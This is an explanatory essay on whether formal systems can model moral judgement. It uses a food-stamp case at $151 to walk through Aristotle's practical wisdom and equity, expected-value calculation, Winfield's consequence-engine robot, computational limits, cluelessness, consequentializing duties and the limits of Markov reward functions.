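# Can formal systems model moral judgement, or only forecast the consequences of choices?

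## What practical judgement is, and what it would mean to model it

Practical judgement is the ability to decide what to do in a particular case, including one that a general rule fits badly. Philosophers have studied it since Aristotle. Computer scientists took up a version of the subject, called machine ethics, when they began to build machines whose actions affect people. People disagree about how much of this ability a formal system can reproduce. A formal system here means any procedure that a computer can run, whether people wrote it as rules or a program learned it from data. Many people think that such a system can at best supply a forecast, an estimate of what will happen if someone takes an action. A person would then have to supply the verdict, which states whether the action is right, wrong, permitted or required.

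A welfare counsellor gives food stamps the same day to families with a gross monthly income of $150 or less. Everyone else may wait up to 45 days. A family comes in with an income of $151. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tested people and language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it) on this case, and 79.1% of the people approved the stamps.

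In the few minutes this takes, a good counsellor foresees that 45 days on that income will probably mean missed meals, and perhaps debt, if she refuses. She knows the rule and its purpose. The limit gets food quickly to people who have almost nothing, and lets the office treat applicants alike without arguing over every file. She notices that the gap is one dollar, and perhaps something the form doesn't cover, such as a newborn. Then she decides to pay, to refuse or to take the file to her supervisor. She can also explain her decision in a way that shows what she would do with a family at $400. A colleague who pays the same family because she happens to like them has made the same decision, but she could not justify it to the next family in the queue.

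People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, one official may accurately forecast the hardship a refusal will cause and refuse anyway, while another may see the need at once but forget why the office has a limit. We have no reason to expect a machine to have either all of these abilities or none.

### Aristotle on practical wisdom and equity

The classical name for the ability to see what one should do in a particular case, and to do it, is *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book VI, Aristotle defines it as "a true and reasoned state of capacity to act" concerning what is good or bad for human beings. He reaches this definition by ruling out scientific knowledge and craft. Science demonstrates what could not be otherwise, and nobody deliberates about that. Craft aims at a product distinct from the making, while good action is its own end.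 He adds that someone who errs on purpose is better at a craft than someone who errs by accident, but that the reverse is true of practical wisdom. A counsellor who wrongs a family on purpose, for example, is worse than one who does so by mistake.

Practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particulars. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Aristotle thinks young people can be good mathematicians and still lack practical wisdom, because they have not lived long enough to become familiar with particulars. Experience gives people an ability closer to sight than to proof, which he compares to perceiving that the figure in front of us is a triangle. In the benefits office, it is easy to accept the general premise that the office should feed the destitute first, but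 hard to see the family on $151 as destitute. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) applies the same idea to planners, arguing that their expertise is rooted in experience and institutions and needs constant renewal, which poses a difficulty for AI systems that learn from a fixed snapshot of data.

Aristotle holds that a correct result is not enough. People can do everything the law requires without being just, if they do it unwillingly or in ignorance. They can also arrive at the right action through an argument with a false step in the middle. He defines cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good goal, and only a good person sees that goal properly, so nobody can be practically wise without being good. He also distinguishes practical wisdom, which involves commanding action, from "understanding", which involves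 only judging. By this distinction, a program that only commented soundly on the counsellor's files would have at most something like understanding.

Yet Aristotle writes that deliberating and calculating are the same thing, so he does not set wisdom against calculation. This is hard to reconcile with any view that assigns calculation to machines and reserves judgement for people.

Aristotle discusses exceptions, cases in which one should not follow a sound general rule, in *Book 5* of the same work. He argues that all law is general, but on some matters no general statement is correct. The lawmaker goes by what holds for the most part, knowing it will sometimes be wrong, and the fault lies in the nature of human affairs. When the general wording doesn't properly cover a case, the right course is to supply what the lawmaker would have said if present. Aristotle calls this equity, a kind of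 justice that corrects legal justice. He compares it to the lead measuring rule that builders used on Lesbos, which bends to the shape of the stone.

Equity does not neatly settle the $151 case. The lawmaker who set the limit at $150 knew that some family would be a dollar over it, and may have wanted the limit to hold anyway, because an exception for that family would invite a claim from the family at $152. If so, there is no oversight to correct. But perhaps the lawmaker picked a round number to identify people who cannot wait 45 days, and would have paid this family without hesitation. The counsellor has to work out which is true, and Aristotle gives her no procedure for doing so.

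### Three families of ethical theory

Philosophers usually sort theories of right action into three families. In *Virtue ethics*, Hursthouse and Pettigrove (2003) compare them using the example of someone in need who obviously should be helped. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, and utilitarians, the best-known kind of consequentialist, will point out that helping maximises well-being. Deontologists judge actions by rules and duties, and will say that helping follows a rule such as treating others as you would like them to treat you. Virtue ethicists start with character, and will say that helping is charitable or benevolent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics*, modern virtue ethics still draws on three Greek ideas: excellence of character, practical wisdom and flourishing.

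None of these theories settles what to do about the extra dollar. A consequentialist might pay to help the family, or refuse because exceptions would delay everyone's applications. A deontologist has a duty to relieve need and a duty to treat applicants alike. A virtue ethicist could appeal to kindness or to fairness. The choice of theory matters more for what a formal system would have to contain: numerical values for outcomes, duties in some order of priority, or a disposition to respond well that nobody has spelled out.

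### Verdicts, process and knowledge

The claim that a system "models" the counsellor's judgement may mean that it reproduces the verdicts of good judges. Testing this is fairly simple, since researchers can give the system and the judges the same cases and compare the answers. Finding good judges is harder, because the majority of respondents may not be practically wise. The claim may also mean that the system reaches those verdicts by a comparable process, so that something in its workings corresponds to foreseeing the 45 days and weighing the purpose of the limit. Comparing answers cannot show this, so researchers have to examine the system's internal states, or change them, and see what happens to the answers. Or the claim may mean that the system knows its verdicts are true, in that it grasps what makes paying the family right and did not reach its verdicts by luck or mimicry. Philosophers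 disagree even about what would count as evidence of such knowledge.

A failure on one of these counts does not show a failure on the others. A program with the single rule "pay anyone up to $155" gives the popular verdict on the $151 family without anything resembling the counsellor's reasoning. Aristotle's false syllogism is the human equivalent. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, a preprint on emotion and character in language models, Zare (2026) points out more generally that the same output can arise from different internal organisations. Zare therefore does not accept outputs that evaluators approve as proof of a disposition that would hold up when circumstances and incentives change.

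Conversely, a newly hired counsellor may reason just as a wise one does and still misjudge the family's situation because she doesn't know what $151 buys. A system that disagrees with the judges may be right where they are mistaken. And a system whose workings look nothing like human thought lacks knowledge only if knowledge requires thinking as humans do, which would need a separate argument. So we cannot infer that a machine's answers will be bad from its lack of understanding, or that it understands from its near-perfect agreement with human judges.

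### Rules that people write and patterns that machines learn

The kind of system matters too. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), early AI treated intelligence as the manipulation of explicit symbols by hand-crafted rules; neural networks introduced learning from data. Machine ethics has the same split. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines, building on an older classification into top-down systems that start from a theory, bottom-up systems that learn, and hybrids.

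A top-down program for the benefits office compares the family's income with the limit of 150. It can make an exception only if a programmer has foreseen that type of case and written a rule for it, such as a five-dollar margin or a clause for infants. A bottom-up system begins with past files and the decisions that counsellors made on them. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs come close to those decisions, and the system then applies the resulting pattern to new files. It may well make an exception for a family one dollar over the limit if the counsellors did, even though nobody wrote a rule for that case.

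The standard complaint that rules cannot anticipate every situation therefore applies to the top-down program but may not apply to the learned one, which can respond to cases its programmers did not foresee. Anyone who thinks that no computer can judge well needs an argument that covers both. Uncodifiability, the claim that no finite set of rules captures what a good judge would decide in every case, covers both only if the numbers inside a trained system count as a set of rules. But learned systems can absorb the mistakes of the counsellors whose files they learned from, and it may be hard to say on what grounds they refused a family, whereas anyone can read the one-line program and object to it.

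Both kinds of system rely on somebody else to describe the family. For Zare, practical wisdom includes being good at estimating which parts of the context matter, so a system that acts well on a ready-made description has shown only part of it.

Some developers now combine the approaches by training a learned system on written reasons. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new document of this sort for its Claude language models (Fortune, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* compares clear rules with cultivated judgement. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and make the model harder to manipulate, but they work badly in situations that their writers did not foresee. Judgement can adapt to such situations but is less predictable. Anthropic generally prefers judgement and calls what it wants "practical wisdom", though it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions.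 A commentary in Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, describes the text as thoroughly Aristotelian. That may be true of its aims, but Anthropic warns that the models' behaviour might not always match the document, so the document is not evidence that a model has practical wisdom.

### The sceptic and the rival

Sceptics hold that machines can calculate consequences but only people can judge. Sison and Redín (2021) defend a version of this view in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*. They argue that a machine, however adaptable, picks the means to a goal that its algorithm has fixed, while a moral agent also chooses the goal. Chess programs choose good moves, but winning at chess is a goal outside the player and covers one activity, whereas the moral good is inseparable from the agent and covers a whole life. Nor is the moral good the best ratio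 of benefit to cost, since justice may require someone to give up everything, as Socrates did. Other writers had said that a cash machine acts consistently with honesty, though not from honesty. Sison and Redín reply that this distinction is no use for a device that cannot depart from its algorithm, and that such a device should be called "reliable". They would presumably say the same of a program that paid the $151 family.

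Sison and Redín also object that existing machines are confined to single domains such as chess, which is no longer true now that language models exist. The argument about goals does not depend on that claim. But it is about process and knowledge, so it leaves open whether a machine's verdicts could match a good counsellor's across many cases.

The main rival view is that judgement is a pattern that machines can learn. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) argue that if practical wisdom comes from experience of particulars, as Aristotle's remark about the young suggests, then a machine that learns from experience is a better candidate for it than one that applies principles. They have in mind reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number as its reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. The moral reward could come from other people's reactions,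 from the machine's reflection on its own past actions, and from watching people of exemplary character.

Berberich and Diepold argue that a virtuous machine appears possible if performing the task well is the same thing as acting virtuously. Sison and Redín deny that it is the same thing, and Aristotle's remarks about people who do just acts without being just support them. Berberich and Diepold do not really contest this point. They set aside whether a machine would have true morality and propose a moral Turing test, on which a machine counts as moral for practical purposes if the people dealing with it cannot tell its moral behaviour from a human being's. Russo (2026), in *Implementing Wisdom. Machines, Phronesis, and the Good Life*, argues that deep learning can help people with practical judgement, but only if they have cultivated wisdom of their own in the meantime.

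Both camps address the question of where goals come from. The sceptic says that a trained machine's goal comes from outside, from whoever set the reward. But a child's sense of justice also comes from outside at first, and Aristotle himself thought that people acquire virtue by habit. The sceptic therefore needs to explain why upbringing gives a person goals of her own while training gives a machine only somebody else's. Berberich and Diepold have something to explain too, because it is not obvious that a machine that learned to copy the counsellor's decisions would also acquire her concern for the family.

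## Choosing an action by forecasting its outcomes

To a consequentialist, the sceptics concede a lot when they accept that machines can calculate consequences. Moral judgement, on this view, consists mostly of forecasting outcomes accurately and ranking them properly.

### The calculation

The standard procedure starts with a list of the available actions. A program simulates each one, which means that it uses a model of the world to work out what might follow. It estimates how probable each outcome is and attaches a number for how good or bad that outcome would be. Then it multiplies each number by its probability, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total. This total is the action's expected value:

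EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here *a* is an action, such as paying the family, and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if someone takes the action, V(o) is the value of the outcome, and Σ is the sum over all possible outcomes.

Suppose a benefits office uses such a program to choose between refusing and paying the family on $151. The family's probability of severe hardship is 0.30 if the office refuses and 0.05 if it pays. Severe hardship counts as a loss of 100, and the payment counts as a loss of 20 whatever happens next. These figures are only illustrative. The program selects the action with the lowest expected loss. Refusing has an expected loss of 0.30 × 100 = 30, and paying has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 + 20 = 25, so the program selects paying.

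The calculation does not use the $150 limit, so the program would treat a family on $149 the same as one on $400 unless the probabilities or losses differed. It needs no exceptions because it applies no rule. But it also leaves out the lawmaker's reasons for having a limit, unless someone can include a breach of the duty to treat applicants alike as a further loss.

Expected value is also only one way to combine the numbers. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) contrasts it with a more cautious rule, which picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of refusing is hardship, at 100, and the worst outcome of paying is hardship despite the payment, at 120. The cautious rule therefore favours refusing the family, even though the forecast is the same. Stenseke points out that the two rules take about the same computing time but differ significantly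 morally.

### A robot that simulates before it moves

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, applied this procedure to a small mobile robot. They gave it a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts how each possible next action would affect the robot and others nearby. Their introductory example has a robot and a human near a hole in the ground. The engine scores each predicted result for danger, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

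| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

A short rule then picks the action. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human, which here means going ahead right and causing a collision. This is simpler than the expected-value formula. The engine predicts a single future for each action, so it needs no probabilities, and the rule puts the human's safety first instead of adding the two scores. (Adding them would select the same action here, with a total of 8 against 10, 20 and 10.)

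In their experiments, Winfield and colleagues used a virtual hole 60 cm square and a second robot in place of the human. The second robot could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible actions of the first robot, looking ten seconds ahead. When alone, the first robot avoided the hole in every run. When the second robot was heading for the hole, the first robot left its route and drove into the second robot's path, and every time the second robot's collision avoidance turned it away from the hole.

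The researchers then added a third robot, so that two stand-ins for people were heading for the hole at once from the same distance. Over 33 runs, the first robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs, including both in 9%, and saved neither in about 42%. In one of the failed runs, its scores favoured neither, so it turned back and forth between them until it was too late to reach either. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so sometimes the engine detected one danger slightly before the other.

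The robot wavered because it had no way to choose between two equally urgent rescues and stick to its choice. It had correctly forecast that both stand-ins were about to reach the hole. Choosing by coin toss would probably have saved more of them. Winfield and colleagues could have added such a rule but deliberately did not, because they thought ethics rather than engineering should determine it.

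Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, calls the robot "minimally ethical" and does not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. According to an article on Robohub, a robotics website, the engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and only blocks the actions that it scores as bad, leaving the rest to the controller. This approach appeals to engineers because they can estimate consequences by simulation. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* concedes that it is much harder to imagine how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

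### Moral arithmetic with people's estimates

An older program has no simulator and relies on the user for the forecast. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, which implements hedonistic act utilitarianism. On this theory, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. For each action and each person affected, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood. JEREMY converts the levels of pleasure to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and displays the action with the highest total. If two actions tie, the theory counts them as equally right, so it would have given the robot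 little help in choosing between them.

Such a coarse scale can change the answer. For the $151 family, a user might reasonably describe both a 30% and a 5% chance of hardship as "not very likely". JEREMY would then score the hardship as −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 under either action. Paying would also be very likely to displease taxpayers slightly, which adds −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 and brings its total to −1.2. JEREMY would therefore recommend refusing, although the finer figures favour paying. A finer scale would avoid this error only if users could supply finer estimates.

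Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of JEREMY might follow utilitarianism better than a person could, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, stay impartial and consider every possible action. They abandoned it because they thought a machine could do this arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong verdict. Most ethicists think utilitarianism conflicts with intuition, since it can permit killing one person to save five. The team's next program, W.D., weighed several duties instead of maximising one quantity (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*).

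### Too many plans to search

Considering every possible action is hard because actions can be combined. The counsellor might pay the family, phone a food bank and write to her supervisor, and the value of doing all three may not equal the sum of their separate values. If the food bank delivers today, for example, the payment matters less. To find the best plan, a program therefore has to evaluate combinations of actions.

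Stenseke shows how quickly the computation becomes unmanageable, even for a program with perfect foresight. He imagines that the program can consult an oracle that instantly gives the correct moral value of any plan. If the program has to pick a single action, the work grows in proportion to the number of available actions. If a plan may contain up to two actions, the work grows with the square of that number, which computers can still manage. But if a plan may contain any of *n* actions, each at most once, an exact algorithm for finding the best plan takes time of the order of 2ⁿ. If the order of the actions also matters, the time grows like the factorial of *n*, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

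With four actions, this means 15 questions to the oracle, or 64 if order matters. With twenty, it means about a million, or more than six quintillion if order matters. At a billion questions a second, the larger number would take about 200 years. The robot avoids this problem only because it chooses one action at a time. Choosing a sequence of five moves from its 30 options would mean searching 24.3 million sequences. Even if simulating each sequence took no longer than simulating a single action does now, the search would take more than four days.

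Real programs have no oracle, so they must also work out the probabilities. They often use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that record which events make which others more or less likely. But computing a probability in a network of arbitrary shape, even approximately, is "NP-hard", meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which computer scientists have no fast general method and do not expect to find one. Finding the best strategy is harder still for an agent that observes only part of its surroundings and has to plan for an endless future. Stenseke cites a proof that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case.

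Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results concern the worst case and the exact optimum, and he acknowledges that they matter little when there are few options, as in the benefits office. Calculation is also fast when the network has a simple structure, such as a chain of causes. Approximation can help too, though he notes that someone then has to decide how far from the best plan is acceptable, and for some problems the gap can be arbitrarily large. The same limits apply to human judges, unless people can find the best plan by some means that no computer could imitate. The counsellor thinks of a few sensible combinations and, like the robot, doesn't search through them all.

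### Effects that nobody can foresee

The robot's forecasts stop after ten seconds, and the office's program might stop after the 45 days that a refused family has to wait, but the effects of their actions continue. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that the effects beyond any such horizon are so large and unpredictable that consequentialism cannot guide anyone. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out the argument in steps. Actions that affect which people come to exist plausibly have massive and inscrutable effects. Many of the most important actions are of this kind, and a great many trivial ones help to cause them. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.

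Greaves (2016) explains in *Cluelessness* why even trivial actions have such effects. If I stop to help an old lady across the road, I delay both of us, and everyone we later get in the way of, by a few seconds. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything this child does that the other possible child would not have done is then partly a result of my stopping. A counsellor who spends ten extra minutes on one family's file likewise delays everybody waiting behind them.

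Greaves argues that an action's effects don't fade with time and that the good and bad ones don't fully cancel out. The number of people whose identity depends on an action grows from one generation to the next. Random effects partly cancel, but the typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of effects, so there is no reason to expect it to be smaller than the benefit of helping one old lady.

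Her own reply is that we only need to know which action has the higher expected value, not which will turn out better. If the office pays, some distant disaster might follow that refusing would have avoided. But the reverse might equally be true, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. If we give the two possibilities equal probability, the unknown effects add the same amount to the 30 and to the 25, so paying stays ahead by 5.

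Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, by which we should give equal probability to possibilities when our evidence favours none of them. The principle contradicts itself if applied without restriction. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know nothing about the colours of the covers. The chance of a red one is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if we count each colour separately. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails but thinks Lenman greatly exaggerates the difficulty for cases like the old lady's, where each possibility has an exact mirror image.

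She does not think the reply works in every case. She thinks we may really be clueless in what she calls complex cases, where nobody would apply the principle of indifference. The benefits office could face such a case if it considered paying every family slightly over the limit. This might win public support for the programme or provoke the legislature into cutting it. There are specific reasons to expect each outcome, so the two are not symmetrical, and it is hard to say how much weight either deserves. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would put even the example of the old lady in doubt.

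Philosophers are still working on the harder cases. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) discusses a 2025 proposal by Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé to set aside everyone for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, and add up the effects on the rest. A program could do this if someone told it whom to set aside. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) instead argues from statistics that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we have good reason to follow strategies based on them.

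Greaves's reply seems good enough for a decision about one family's food stamps. In any case, cluelessness is a poor reason for preferring a person's judgement to a machine's. As Greaves notes, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so the problem doesn't only affect consequentialists. The counsellor also can't predict the effects of a decision over the next century any better than her computer can.

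### What someone has to supply first

The calculation needs a list of actions before it can begin. Winfield and colleagues gave their robot a fixed grid of points to drive to, and JEREMY compares whatever actions the user types in. The office's program had only two options, paying and refusing. Suppose that a call to a food bank costs 2 and reduces the probability of hardship to 0.15. Its expected cost is 17, well below the 25 for paying. The program would miss this option, however accurate its forecasts were, because the call is not on its list.

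The calculation also needs a description of the outcomes. "Severe hardship" covers both a week of missed meals and an eviction, and the program treats them as equal because someone gave them the same label. If the family has a newborn and the form has no box for one, the newborn cannot affect the result. Somebody must notice these omissions before a more detailed model can correct them. The robot's model of its world was also fixed in advance, so it could not respond to changes in its surroundings.

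Finally, someone has to supply the values. If severe hardship counted as 80 instead of 100, refusing and paying would each have an expected cost of 24, and the program would rank them equally. The office could check its estimate of 0.30 by following up the families it refuses, but those visits could not show whether severe hardship is five times as bad as the cost of a payment or only four.

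## Whether duties can be written as a ranking of outcomes

The benefits office's program paid the family on $151 despite the income limit, because paying had an expected loss of 25 and refusing had one of 30. Now suppose the office also counts breaking its own rule as a loss of 10. Paying certainly breaks the rule, so its expected loss rises to 35 while refusing stays at 30, and the program refuses. The program now follows a duty, although its forecast is the same and it still picks the option with the lowest total.

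The office has entered the duty as one more outcome, so the common complaint that a system which only ranks outcomes must miss duties doesn't apply here. The figure of 10 also allows exceptions. The program would pay a family despite the limit if the payment cut the family's risk of severe hardship by more than 30 percentage points, because the benefit would then exceed the 20 for the payment plus the 10 for the breach. For the family on $151, the cut is 25 points. The duty therefore works much like what the philosopher W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty, one that counts in every case where it applies but that another duty can outweigh.

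### The general method

Consequentialising a moral theory means rewriting it as an instruction to bring about the outcome ranked best. Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take the features of an action that the theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If it forbids this absolutely, the ranking compares options on broken promises first and uses other consequences only to separate options that tie. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, argues that the method works for any plausible theory.

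The recipe needs a broad definition of an outcome. Utilitarians tend to count only what an action causes, so for them a breach of the $150 limit would matter through its effects, such as complaints from other applicants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually count everything that would be the case if someone performed the action. That includes the action itself, so the breach can count as bad even if nobody hears of it.

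Counting bad actions as bad outcomes creates a difficulty when one bad action would prevent more of them. Suppose a man will kill two innocent people unless a bystander kills one. If every killing is equally bad, one killing ranks above two, so the bystander should kill. Many people think she must not. In their view, a right limits what she may do, even when violating it would mean fewer violations overall. A milder version of the problem arises in the office. If a breach lowers an outcome's score by 10 whoever commits it, a counsellor should break the rule once to stop two colleagues from each breaking it.

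Consequentialisers usually respond by making the ranking relative to the agent. For the bystander, an outcome in which she kills one person ranks below one in which the man kills two. The Encyclopedia's example is Abe, who could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. An onlooker has no good reason to prefer that Abe keep his promise, but Abe does have one, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises.

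This isn't enough if all the killings would be the bystander's own. Suppose that unless she kills one person today, she will kill two tomorrow. Under a ranking that merely puts her own killings at the bottom, she should kill today. To forbid this, the ranking must also be relative to the time of the choice, so that what she does now counts for more than what she will do later. A programmer can easily arrange this by replacing the value V(o) in the expected-value formula with V(o, i, t), where *i* is the person choosing and *t* is the time of the choice.

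It is harder to say what such a ranking measures. A review of Portmore's later book, *Commonsense Consequentialism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews repeats Mark Schroeder's worry that "good relative to me" may not be a coherent idea, since it means neither good overall nor good for me. Portmore responds by ranking outcomes according to what the agent has most reason to prefer, without calling them better or worse. What an agent has most reason to prefer can vary from person to person. As Dreier points out, it seems fitting for me to prefer my children's safety to your children's, and for you to prefer the reverse.

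### Three conditions

Brown asked which theories the method cannot handle. He tried to define consequentialism as generously as possible, though he kept the idea that there is one thing, the good, which everybody ought to maximise. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if exactly one ranking of possible worlds fits its verdicts, so that an action is right whenever its world ranks at least as high as that of every alternative, and wrong otherwise. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

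- Agent neutrality: which options are right doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right option.
- Dominance: if one option is right and another is wrong in some choice, the second is wrong in every choice that includes the first.

The bystander's prohibition fails agent neutrality, because she and the man have to avoid different things. Brown argues that a single ranking of pairs, each made up of a world and a person, would not solve this, because a theory never picks out just one such ranking. Each person compares worlds only as they are for that person, so no verdict depends on whether a world paired with one person ranks above a world paired with another. We can change those cross-person comparisons freely, so many rankings fit the theory equally well. Nathan Robert Howard disagrees with Brown, arguing in *Consequentialism and the Agent's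 Point of View* that even a theory with agent-neutral value is consistent with such prohibitions. Their dispute is about which theories should be called consequentialist, and a program can store a separate ranking for each person whichever side is right.

A theory fails the second condition if it absolutely forbids violating rights and some situations make a violation unavoidable. Dreier thinks any theory with such dilemmas is implausible. The Encyclopedia describes another response, a circular ranking with A above B, B above C and C above A. Every option then has another above it, so every option is wrong. A program that gives each outcome a number cannot use this ranking, because A's number would have to be larger than itself.

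Brown's clearest example of a failure of dominance is a theory on which people may do less than the best as long as they come close. On one version, an option is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best option would. If three options produce 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the first is right and the second is wrong. If the third produces 60 instead, the cut-off falls to 80, so the first and second are both right. No fixed ranking can give both results if the right options are always the highest-ranked ones available. But a formal system can still model the theory, because a short program can find the highest score, multiply it by 0.8 and permit every option at or above the result.

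Brown thinks these limits help consequentialism, since a view that could absorb every rival would be empty. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that the method fails even for Aristotelian and Kantian ethics. Either the ranking leaves out features that matter in those theories, and its verdicts differ from theirs, or it includes them and the result is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. This seems plausible at least for Aristotle. If acting justly requires acting from a just character, the counsellor's character has to be part of the outcome's description, and it is then unclear what judging actions by their outcomes adds.

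### Matching the verdicts but reversing the explanation

Even when the verdicts match, critics object that the rewritten theory gets the explanation backwards. Ross and E. F. Carritt argued that if broken promises are bad, this is only because it is wrong to break them. In the office example, the breach lowers an outcome's score by 10 because it would be unfair to other families above the limit, so the lower score can't be what makes it unfair.

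This objection can be raised against one way of building the ranking, which the Encyclopedia calls the Footian Procedure, after the philosopher Philippa Foot. The procedure ranks the outcomes of actions that the original theory permits above the outcomes of those it forbids. Where this is possible, the ranking is guaranteed to match the theory, but somebody has to know the theory's verdicts before building it. If the office sets the penalty for a breach above 5, the program refuses the family, and if the penalty is below 5, the program pays. Whoever picks 10 has therefore already decided this case, though the same penalty may also settle cases that nobody had considered.

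How much the objection matters depends on why someone consequentialises. Dreier holds that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If so, consequentialising can't get the explanation backwards, because the two theories don't really differ in explanation. Seth Lazar, a deontologist, consequentialises so that he can apply decision theory to his duties when information is incomplete, and he doesn't need the ranking of outcomes to explain anything.

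Philosophers who consequentialise because they believe consequentialism have to answer the objection directly. They reply that their critics have the order wrong. Every intentional action, they argue, aims at some way for the world to be, even if only a world in which the person is running, so it is natural to think that our reasons for acting come from our reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. They also avoid the Footian Procedure by revising their judgements about actions and outcomes in light of each other until the two cohere, accepting that they may have to give up some of their original verdicts.

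Christopher Howard objects that this still gives the wrong reason. Suppose that the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. On the rewritten theory, you must not kill because you ought to prefer that you yourself do not kill, which seems self-indulgent. The real reason is surely that the sixth person is not there for you to use. The Encyclopedia offers a consequentialist reply, that one reason can rest on another. Your duty to respect the sixth person may be why you ought to prefer not to kill him, and that preference may be why killing him is wrong. This is consistent, but it explains the wrong mostly by respect for the victim, which was the deontologist's explanation to begin with.

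The reason behind a number also matters in practice. Two offices might use identical programs that give a breach a penalty of 10, one out of fairness and the other because auditors fine it for every payment above the limit. Their verdicts would be the same. If the auditors stop issuing fines, the second office should delete the penalty and the first should keep it, but nobody could learn this from the programs.

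### Rewards that depend only on the present case

Philosophers rank whole worlds, each of which includes everything the office has ever done. Learning programs usually score smaller pieces than this. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number to each situation or action, and the program maximises the total. Many researchers assume that a designer can express any goal in this way.

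In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption mathematically. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on anything earlier. The state is the program's description of its situation, and a policy assigns one action to every state. In one of the tasks they considered, the designer has a set of acceptable policies and wants a reward that makes all of them optimal and no others.

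Suppose family A applies on Monday and family B on Tuesday, both with an income of $151. The office would accept paying both or refusing both, but not paying one and refusing the other. It might try rewards of 3 for paying A, 1 for refusing A, 1 for paying B and 3 for refusing B.

| Policy | Reward for A | Reward for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay both | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Refuse both | 1 | 3 | 4 |
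| Pay A, refuse B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Refuse A, pay B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two acceptable policies, "pay both" and "refuse both", tie as the office wanted, but paying A and refusing B scores higher than either. No other choice of rewards would fix this. The two acceptable policies together use each of the four rewards once, and so do the two mixed policies, which pay one claim and refuse the other. Both pairs therefore have the same combined total. If both acceptable policies reach the highest possible total, the mixed policies must average that total, and since neither can exceed it, both must equal it. Any Markov reward that makes "pay both" and "refuse both" optimal therefore makes every mixture optimal as well.

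Abel and colleagues give the mirror image of this example, in which a program with two states and two actions has to choose a different action in each state. They report that the result holds for any discounting of later rewards and any way that actions lead from one state to another. No Markov reward can express another of their examples either, in which a program moving around a grid can pick any direction but has to keep going that way.

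The designer could relax the requirement and accept any reward that ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, even if the acceptable policies get different totals. This works for some tasks. If the office only wanted to avoid refusing both families, it could use a reward of 1 per payment. Paying both families would then total 2, paying only one would total 1, and refusing both would total 0. The relaxed requirement doesn't help with equal treatment, where the acceptable policies are paying both families and refusing both. Their two totals add up to the same sum as the totals for the two policies that pay only one family, so they cannot both be higher.

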